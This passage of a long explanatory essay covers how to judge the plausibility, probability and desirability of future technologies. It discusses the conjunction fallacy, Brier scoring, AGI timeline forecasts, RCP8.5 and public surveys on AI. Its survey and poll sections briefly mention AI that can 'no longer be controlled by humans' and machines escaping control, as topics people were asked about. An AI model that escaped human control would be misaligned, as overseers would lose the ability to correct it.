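For house prices, the range was about twice as wide with "surprising" as with "plausible". If the word had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. More of the extra width came from the high values than from the low ones, perhaps because a price cannot fall below zero.

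The result for deaths is much weaker. The average of 39,935 depends on a few very large guesses, since the standard deviation in that group was over 124,000. With the complex diagram, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible". Derbyshire and colleagues report a significant difference between the two words overall (p = 0.030), but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

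"Plausible" did not reliably produce a wider range than "probable", and in two of the four rows its range was narrower. With the simple and complex diagrams combined, the difference was not significant for deaths, but "plausible" produced a wider range for house prices (p = 0.039, again on a one-sided test). The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it reports no significant difference between the two words. The complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect in either subject.

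At the end, participants rated how well eleven statements described the word they had been given. According to the abstract, they understood "probable" and "plausible" similarly, but the ratings are more mixed. Among people who had worked with "surprising", ratings of the likelihood and plausibility statements rose and fell together. People who had worked with "plausible" distinguished "likely to happen" from "follows from an understandable and compelling story". They seem to have had some sense that a coherent story differs from a likely one, even if it did little to change the numbers they gave.

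The experiment is also a limited test of the scenario method. Participants had to give "a plausible high value", which can be quite ordinary, while Stage 4 asks for the most *extreme* value that is still plausible. Part of the effect follows from the definition of "surprising", which excludes ordinary values. The participants were strangers working alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real exercise may bring specialists together for several days. The researchers measured how wide the ranges were, not how often they contained the actual outcome.

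Even so, the burden of proof is on those who say that the word "plausible" widens people's thinking, and this experiment provides little evidence for their claim. Derbyshire and colleagues propose asking for surprising values at Stage 4 instead. That would probably widen the range, but it could also let in outcomes with no credible path to them. It may be better to use both words. A workshop leader could first ask for surprising values, then test whether each is plausible by asking what would have to happen for it to come true, and drop only those for which nobody can find an answer.

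### Why detail convinces people

Stage 8 turns each outcome into a story, and adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable, although it can't make it more probable. *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports questions put to 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

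The second figure cannot be right if the first one is. Every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended, so for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. Each analyst saw only one version, so the contradiction appeared only between the two groups' answers. A break in relations with no stated cause is hard to picture. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so the analysts could readily imagine an invasion causing the break. Adding the invasion made the story more convincing, even though it also made it less likely.

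The same thing happens in longer stories. Suppose the Berlin story needs ten steps, including lighter batteries, a change in the rules, landing pads on enough roofs and a company willing to lose money for several years. Suppose too that each step has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, and yet the whole story fails about nine times in ten. For the story to have a better than even chance, each step would need a probability of more than 93 percent.

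This calculation gives the chance of the whole story. The chance of its outcome alone is higher, because drones could come to deliver a quarter of Berlin's parcels in other ways, such as by dropping them at shared lockers instead of on roofs. If there were five independent routes, each with a 10.7 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 43 percent. A detailed story can make its own route seem too likely and other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic too, since they can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a modest chance.

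Detail is still useful for judging plausibility, since nobody can check a path that nobody has described, but it shouldn't make anyone think the future is more likely. Adding detail also takes work that may be unnecessary for planners. In slides on the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000, the energy analyst Granger Morgan remarks that virtually no one used most of the detail in the scenarios' storylines. Most climate modellers needed only a set of plausible paths for future emissions.

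### Trends that continue without an explanation

Sometimes there is good evidence that a future is likely before anyone can describe how it would come about. By around 2000, the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every two years for decades. The semiconductor industry published a roadmap of the improvements needed to continue the trend, and coloured a target red if nobody knew how to manufacture what it required. Many of the targets a few years ahead were red, and engineers called this the "red brick wall". One problem was that the insulating layer in each transistor was becoming so thin that current leaked through it.

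An engineer who insisted on knowing how it could be done could reasonably have called another decade of doubling implausible, while a forecaster who knew only the past record would have correctly expected the trend to last at least some years longer. Intel began selling chips with a new insulator made from a hafnium compound in 2007, and manufacturers began changing the shape of the transistor in about 2011.

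The rule that every probable future is plausible still holds here if present understanding includes the record of a trend as well as explanations of it. In 2000 nobody could name the solutions, but everyone in the industry knew which companies would look for them, how much they could spend and why they had to keep looking, and that was enough to outline a path. People who require a full mechanism before calling a future plausible will be late to notice futures like this one.

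A trend's record alone is weaker evidence, however. The clock speeds of desktop processors also rose steeply for many years, but levelled off just below 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. A forecaster who extended both trends would have been right about the first and badly wrong about clock speeds. The MIT energy researcher Sergey Paltsev similarly notes that energy scenarios have tended to overestimate how closely the future will resemble the recent past. When a trend has no explanation, it makes sense to look for what could stop it and to extend it less far into the future.

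### A checklist

Five questions cover most of what the accounts and examples suggest checking. The table applies them to the Berlin claim as things stand in 2026.

| | Question | Berlin drones, a quarter of parcels in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | What has to happen between now and then, in what order, and is there time? | Thousands of landing places, new rules and a large fleet, all within fourteen years |
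| Mechanism | Why would each step lead to the next? | Unclear for flats, since somebody or something has to take the parcel from the roof to the door |
| Actors' motives | Who would have to act, what would they gain, and who would try to stop them? | Companies would save wages. Tenants get noise, and people in a Canberra suburb complained about exactly that during a trial in 2018 |
| Consistency | Can all parts of the story be true together, and do they fit the rest of what people expect? | Much of central Berlin is restricted airspace, so the story needs exceptions on a large scale |
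| Known precedents | Has anything similar happened, at what size and how fast? | Medical deliveries in Rwanda and small services in suburbs, but nothing close to a quarter of a large city's parcels |

The answers can't be added up into a score, because a story whose parts contradict each other is implausible however good its precedents are. Lacking a precedent is much less serious, since anything new lacks one. The importance of each question also depends on the subject. Motives matter most for a political future, such as an agreement on AI between the United States and China, while the mechanism matters most for a new battery.

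On these answers, the Berlin claim is possible but not very plausible. The main problem is the lack of a mechanism for getting parcels from the roof to the door, and the second is the tenants. A claim that drones will deliver 2 percent of the parcels, mostly medicines and urgent spare parts, is much more plausible because it needs few roofs and has precedents elsewhere. The larger claim would become more plausible if a company found a cheap way to deliver to flats, or if another large city reached 10 percent first.

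## How to put a probability on a future technology

Calling a future plausible leaves open how likely it is. To estimate a probability, a forecaster can define what would count as the event, start from a base rate or a trend, break the event into conditional steps, spread the probability over every year it could happen, and score the forecast later. In an invented example, a transport planner in a medium-sized city wants to know, at the end of 2026, when driverless taxis will start carrying paying passengers there.

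### From a question to a distribution

The planner first needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding later whether the forecast came true. She might say that the service starts on the first day that, according to the city's licensing office, any adult can book and pay for a ride with no employee in the car. If she left out "with no employee in the car", a company could claim success with a safety driver at the wheel. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about automated forecasters, says that gaming of the criteria is a constant nuisance on prediction markets, where people bet on events.

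Next she looks for a base rate, meaning how often the same thing has happened in similar cases. If companies have announced driverless taxis in 30 comparable cities and started within a year in 6 of them, the base rate for 2027 is 20 percent. The hard part is deciding which cities are comparable. If she counts only cities with snowy winters, she might find one start in eight cities.

When a quantity has been growing steadily, a forecaster can extend the trend instead, but has to decide how much past data to use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace seen since 2024 or fall back to the older, slower one, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and his forecasts were too low.

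The planner can check her base rate by splitting the event into steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". She might put the chance of a permit in 2027 at 50 percent, the chance that the company launches if it has a permit at 60 percent, and the chance that no serious crash elsewhere stops the launch at 80 percent. The product is 24 percent, close enough to 20 that she has no strong reason to change her mind. A product of 2 percent would have meant that one of the two estimates contained a mistake worth finding.

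The city council may ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a launch in 2027 if the council pays a subsidy. Such forecasts are easy to misread because councils tend to offer subsidies when a company is already close to launching, so launches could be common after subsidies even if the money made no difference. Astral Codex Ten calls this a known flaw in conditional forecasting, because people who ask for these forecasts usually want to know what an action would cause.

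Finally, the planner states a whole distribution rather than a single date.

| Service starts in | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 23% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

In the planner's distribution, the most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, the first year by the end of which the service is more likely than not to have started. A newspaper could truthfully report that she considers 2027 the most likely year, and readers would probably conclude that she expects taxis in 2027, although she puts the chance of that at only 20 percent. The distribution has no mean because it includes the possibility that the service never starts, which has no date to average.

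The mode comes early partly because a service can start only once. If a service that had not yet started had a 20 percent chance of starting each year, the probability of a start would be 20 percent in 2027, 16 percent in 2028 (20 percent of the remaining 80) and about 13 percent in 2029. The first year would be the most likely even though nothing about it was special. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI, gives another reason for the long tail of late dates in its distributions. It expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly later on, which spreads the later possibilities over many years. Readers of a forecast or scenario therefore need to know which kind of date it gives. Todd makes this point about the scenario *AI 2027*, whose dates he calls modal.

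### Scoring the forecast

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The planner gave a 20 percent chance to a start in 2027. If no service starts that year, she scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If one does, she scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

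Forecasters cannot expect to improve this score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.30 if they claim to be certain it will happen. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes a newer version, the Brier Index, which converts the score to a percentage so that a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 50 and one with perfect foresight gets 100. The conversion does not change anyone's rank.

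A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Over many questions, some people do consistently well, and researchers call the best of them superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of October 2025, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the language model GPT-4.5 (0.101). AI systems have since caught up on at least some kinds of question. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026.

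These records cover months rather than decades. The same article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That result does not test a forecast for 2050. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, has a similar limit. Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest horizons, though the firm sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in how they compare with AI.

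A forecaster with a view about 2050 can still say what it implies for next year, and others can score that prediction. Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had also given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one with a Millennium Prize, by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to such a problem in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm it, his squared error on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86.

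Most of the forecasters Todd checked underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, and superforecasters underestimated it more than AI experts did. Todd says that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Many of the errors about capabilities come from one mistake about the speed of the trend, so they count for less than the same number of independent errors would. They are still a reason to suspect that forecasters who underestimated what AI could do by 2026 have also predicted later milestones too late.

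### When multiplying goes wrong

Splitting an event into steps makes a forecaster's assumptions visible, but the product can be far too low. One reason is that the steps may share a cause. Consider five steps, each with a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Now suppose that all of them depend on investment. In a boom, which has a 50 percent chance, each step has a 90 percent chance, and in a slump each has 10 percent. Each step taken alone still has a 50 percent chance, but the chance of all five is

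0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295,

or nearly 30 percent. The formula for conditional steps handles this correctly, provided that the forecaster really imagines a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded before judging the next one. That is hard to do. Having seen four steps succeed, one should be almost sure of a boom and put the fifth at about 90 percent, but it is tempting to write down 50 again.

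The product is also too low if the list leaves out other routes to the same outcome, as with the Berlin delivery drones.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known application of this method to AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a probability of between about 10 and 45 percent by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and deployment at scale. They multiplied ten estimates, each meant to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded.

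| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
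| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name the same two errors: omitted routes and estimates that ignore the earlier steps. They believe they avoided both because they kept the steps general and adjusted several numbers for a world already on its way to AGI. For instance, they raised their estimate of the risk of war because a country facing a rival with AGI might lash out.

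That defence is only partly convincing. AI would not have to learn faster than a person if developers could train one system slowly and then copy it millions of times, so the 40 percent step leaves out a route. If the technology were in wide use by 2033, a war in 2038 would come too late to prevent it, so the derailment steps should carry less risk when the earlier steps happen quickly.

The running-cost estimate matters more than either. It assumes that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which makes imitating it expensive. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. Raising the 16 percent to 80 would make the final probability five times higher, but still only 2 percent.

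Since 2023, AI has improved quickly at mathematics, programming and research, which makes the algorithm and learning estimates look low. But replacing both with 100 percent raises the product only to 1.7 percent, because the estimates for cost, robots, chips and derailments still lower it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected "stunning advancements" that would fall short of their definition, so rapid progress alone doesn't show they were wrong. Nobody can score the forecast before 2043 unless the event happens first. Still, 0.4 percent is a very confident forecast when one disputed input can change the result fivefold.

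### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Some scenario planners would object to putting a probability on a future technology. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents scenario planning as a way to explore plausible futures "without trying to predict the future". The best-known argument over this position took place in *Nature* in 2001.

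The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 emissions scenarios the year before and declined to say which were more likely. From these and a range of climate models, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous end of such a range is. He argued that if experts gave no probabilities, less knowledgeable users would supply their own. Their estimates would depend on how they spread probability across the range. The chance of warming above 4.5 °C is 30 percent if every temperature in the range is equally likely, but 17 percent if the middle is most likely and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at both ends.

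Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observation, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. In their view, presenting expert guesses as probabilities would hide uncertainty rather than measure it.

An episode at NASA's Johnson Space Center, described by Chermack and colleagues, gives this reply some support. In 2005 the centre's planners wrote three scenarios, one of which had the centre linking NASA with commercial and international partners. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios in 2006, and many of the leaders did so because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. If anyone had asked them for probabilities, they would presumably have given that future a very low one, which would have looked like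 a good reason to ignore it. SpaceX, a private company, first flew NASA astronauts to orbit in 2020. But the leaders dismissed the scenario even without numbers, and a written probability would at least have let later critics score their judgment.

Leaving the numbers out also causes problems for the people who use scenarios. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published. The companies' assumptions about temperature varied so widely that investors could hardly compare them, and firms could pick favourable futures. Another study in the same journal issue found that scenario stories often lack the numerical detail needed to decide how much to bid for another company.

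Schneider argues more convincingly on whether probabilities are needed, since anyone who spends money on flood defences is acting on some view of how likely floods are. Grübler and Nakicenovic are right that such numbers are opinions, and that a single curve can hide how little evidence supports it. Planners can use both plausibility and probability, as Ramírez and Selin recommend. A planning team could first write its stories without numbers, so that nobody discards an odd one too early, and then estimate how likely each broad outcome is, rather than each detailed story.

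In cases of deep uncertainty, experts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere recommend asking instead how likely an outcome would have to be before it changed the decision. A charging depot that costs the planner's city €4 million and saves it €10 million if driverless taxis arrive by 2030 is worth building at any probability of their arrival above 40 percent. An optimist who puts that probability at 75 percent and a doubter who puts it at 45 percent can both support building the depot without settling their disagreement.

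### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Schneider's warning came true for a later set of climate scenarios. In 2011 researchers published four Representative Concentration Pathways without attaching probabilities to them. The pathways are named after the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. It assumed a large population, slow improvements in energy efficiency and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100.

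Several factors helped turn this high case into the expected one. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four that assumed no climate policy, so it was the natural comparison for studies of what policy could achieve. Its strong warming also made effects easier to detect in climate models. Its developers had described it as a fairly conservative version of business as usual, but many later papers and news reports dropped the qualification and presented it as what would happen if the world carried on as before. The IPCC was more accurate in 2014, when it said that without additional efforts, emissions would lead to somewhere between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5.

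Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the label in *Nature* in 2020. They called RCP8.5 highly unlikely because clean energy had become cheaper and the coal boom had not continued, and they thought warming of about 3 °C was more likely under the policies of the time. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year because cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of it. That is a reasonable argument for using it to study the next few decades, but the pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a close match so far is weak evidence about 2100.

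The IPCC's 2021 report noted that researchers considered the likelihood of such high emissions low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate-model experiments, go further and call the old high end implausible, and their own highest scenario lies below it. RCP8.5 remains useful as a stress test, partly because warming soils and oceans could release more carbon than models project. The original assumption about coal may have been fair for its time, but continuing to treat a pathway chosen to be high as the expected one was a mistake.

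### How far current AI forecasts differ

Forecasts for advanced AI now range from next year to the second half of the century. At the later end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

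The AI Futures Project's regular updates are at the early end of the range. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with this system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 and a good chance of something stronger before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting.

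| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80 percent before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80 percent before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
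| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028, without such a slowdown |
| thezvi | A superhuman AI researcher, as defined by the AI Futures Project | Under 50 percent in 2027 |

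Some of the gap exists because the forecasters are predicting different things. Automating AI research is narrower than automating every desk job, so it should come no later. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much, while the panel's experts had to allow for that possibility. The AI Futures Project was vague about this until August 2026, when it acknowledged that some of its forecasters had been assuming no slowdown, although its published materials implied that they had adjusted for one.

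The panel's "2050" is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The chance of that is only 80 percent, so the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches about 62 percent, which is around 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the published figures. The main text defines the milestone using the 90th percentile, but a footnote sets a higher bar, outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The question also asks what panellists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. In 2025 the institute had to reword a report that presented the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario as if it were the scenario's probability.

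But definitions cannot explain most of the gap. The strongest milestone of Lifland and colleagues requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet they expect it much sooner. Multiplying the experts' 80 and 25 percent gives AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2039, while even the most cautious forecaster among Lifland and colleagues gives the stronger system a 35 percent chance before 2028. The experts' version must also be on sale and meet a cost limit, but those conditions would hardly account for a decade's difference. People disagree even when they answer identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

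The main disagreement seems to be over whether AI will speed up its own development. A simple model in the AI Futures Project's August update shows how much the forecast depends on this. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. If today's speed-up were only 1.04 times, which he treats as roughly the lowest credible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030. Three methods gave him similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that the team may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming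 its existing views.

Within three months they had changed their minds, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation, had studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance under even their most aggressive model.

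Such a surprise is a good reason to move the forecast earlier, but also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues have not yet worked out why the model failed. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The estimates for 2027 also assume that the acceleration continues or grows. Cotra (2026) writes in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. The panel's experts answered before the report existed, and an updated survey might well give earlier dates.

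The first real test of these forecasts will come at the start of 2028. If AI that can automate all white-collar work has not arrived by then, a forecaster who gave it 65 percent will score 0.42, one who gave it 35 percent will score 0.12, and one who gave it 2 percent will score almost zero. If it has arrived, the same three will score 0.12, 0.42 and 0.96. If companies or governments deliberately slow development before then, nobody will be able to score the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, because those forecasts assume no such slowdown.

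## How to judge whether a future is preferable

Two people can agree that superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. To check a claim that a future is preferable, others need to know which values the claim is based on, whose interests it takes into account, what the alternative is and what people would have to give up to reach that future.

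### What a preference has to specify

Someone who judges transport mainly by road deaths may welcome the planner's driverless taxis, while someone who judges it mainly by secure jobs may not, even if both accept the same forecasts. The gains and losses also fall on different people. A blind resident could travel alone at night, and a taxi driver could lose their job. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. He pictures driverless trucks running day and night along the interstate, and his main worry about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. Cheaper freight might leave most people better off, but for him it probably wouldn't make up for losing his job.

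Whether a future is preferable depends on what it is compared with. Driverless taxis might be better than the night buses a city has now but worse than the extra buses it could run for the same money. It also depends on what happens along the way, including any crashes during the trial years, even if the finished service turns out to be very safe.

We can judge a future by the values people hold now or by those of the people who will live in it, and it is hard to say which to use. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remarks that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting, and would have imagined our well-fed society as devoid of purpose. His example is a good reason not to rely too much on present values. But people get used to bad conditions, so a later generation's acceptance of its circumstances does not show that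 they were worth choosing.

### The best future and the best plan

A future can be the best anyone can imagine and still be a bad one to aim for. Suppose the planner's city gives its present transport a value of 0. In the best future anyone has proposed, shared driverless cars replace nearly all private ones and the car parks become gardens, which is worth 100. If the city tries for it, the chance of success is only 10 percent, and a failure would waste enough money to leave the city at −15. A modest plan, with driverless taxis that serve only the railway station at night, is worth 30 if it works and −5 if it fails, and it has a 70 percent chance of working. The expected value of a plan is

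p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure),

where p is the chance of success and V is the value of each result. That comes to −3.5 for the ambitious plan and 19.5 for the modest one. The city can consistently prefer the first future and choose the second plan. It should switch only if the ambitious plan's chance of success rises above 30 percent.

Whether an end state is worth having can also depend on how we reach it. Safe driverless taxis in 2035, after careful trials, are better than the same service in 2030 after forty deaths, unless the earlier service would save more than forty lives in those five years. The comparison should include the people who would die because of the delay, even though nobody can identify them in advance.

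Amodei's essay is unusually clear that it describes a best case, a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He calls this world plausible on that condition but says he does not know whether it is realistic. He also concedes that some people may not find it desirable.

### Judging value and likelihood separately

The expected-value calculation needs a value and a probability. The city should get them from different people, or at least in different sessions, because people who want an outcome tend to overrate its chances. It could ask one group to estimate how likely each plan is to succeed, without telling them which one the mayor favours. It could ask another group to assume that each future has already arrived and rate how good it is. Without that instruction, people who doubt that a plan will work may mark its outcome down as unrealistic, and doubt about the plan then counts twice,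 in the value and in the probability.

### What people expect of AI and what they want

Some surveys about AI ask about likelihood and value separately. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people who roughly matched the population of Germany. Each person saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do or cause within ten years. Participants rated each one on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative. The last question began "Assuming this development comes true", so people were asked to judge the development's value regardless of how likely they thought it was.

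In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the public's ratings averaged 13 for likelihood and −20 for value, and the experts' averaged 25 and −4. These averages depend on which statements the researchers chose, so the ratings of individual statements are more informative.

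| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Value, public | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 69 | 60 | 4 | 50 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | −51 | −67 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | −34 | 3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | −46 | −51 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | −5 | −15 | 7 | 15 |
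| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | −43 | −81 |

Experts and the public both expect AI to destroy many jobs, but only the public minds much. Some experts may have answered neutrally because they expect new jobs to follow. Both groups think losing control of AI would be bad, but they disagree about whether it will happen. Evidence about how controllable AI is could narrow that disagreement, but it would do little to narrow the one about how bad the job losses would be.

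Among the public, expectation and value were almost unrelated. The correlation across the 71 statements was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across people it was 0.04, so those who expected more of the statements to come true liked them about as much, on average, as others did. Among the experts, the correlation across people was 0.39, so those who expected more of the statements to come true also tended to be more positive about them.

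The experts' hopes may have influenced their forecasts, but there are other possible explanations. People who think AI will achieve a great deal and that this will be good may be the ones who choose to work on it. The random draw of statements may also have contributed, because an expert who happened to get several about AI threatening or destroying humanity would have given low ratings for both likelihood and value, whatever their hopes.

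The public and the experts also seem to weigh risks and benefits differently. In a statistical model of the value ratings, perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. Two people could therefore agree on a technology's risks and benefits and still disagree about whether they wanted it.

Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their survey ratings are quick reactions rather than considered judgements. The median participant finished the whole survey in under ten minutes. The public rated AI "misused by criminals" (−66) lower than the destruction of humanity (−43), an ordering few people would defend on reflection. Each expert average comes from only about 25 people, because each expert saw about a fifth of the statements. The same people also gave both ratings in one sitting, so a cheerful or gloomy mood could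 have affected both.

Even researchers who measure likelihood and desirability separately can confuse them. Brauner and colleagues write that a third of the AI experts in an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, considered superintelligence bad or extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom actually reported that the experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, which is an estimate of probability rather than the share of experts who dislike the prospect.

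### Polls on the pace of AI

Recent pollsters have mostly asked about the path to a future rather than the future itself. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". These answers do not show what pace people would prefer, or why. Some who chose "too fast" may have been thinking of job losses, and others of machines that escape control.

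Asking survey respondents to choose between options makes their answers clearer, but also easier to influence through wording. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 wanted AI developed carefully to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the Axios Harris 100 poll, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent wanted rapid progress despite errors. The Axios Harris wording favours the cautious answer because it pairs rapid progress with errors, which hardly anyone wants.

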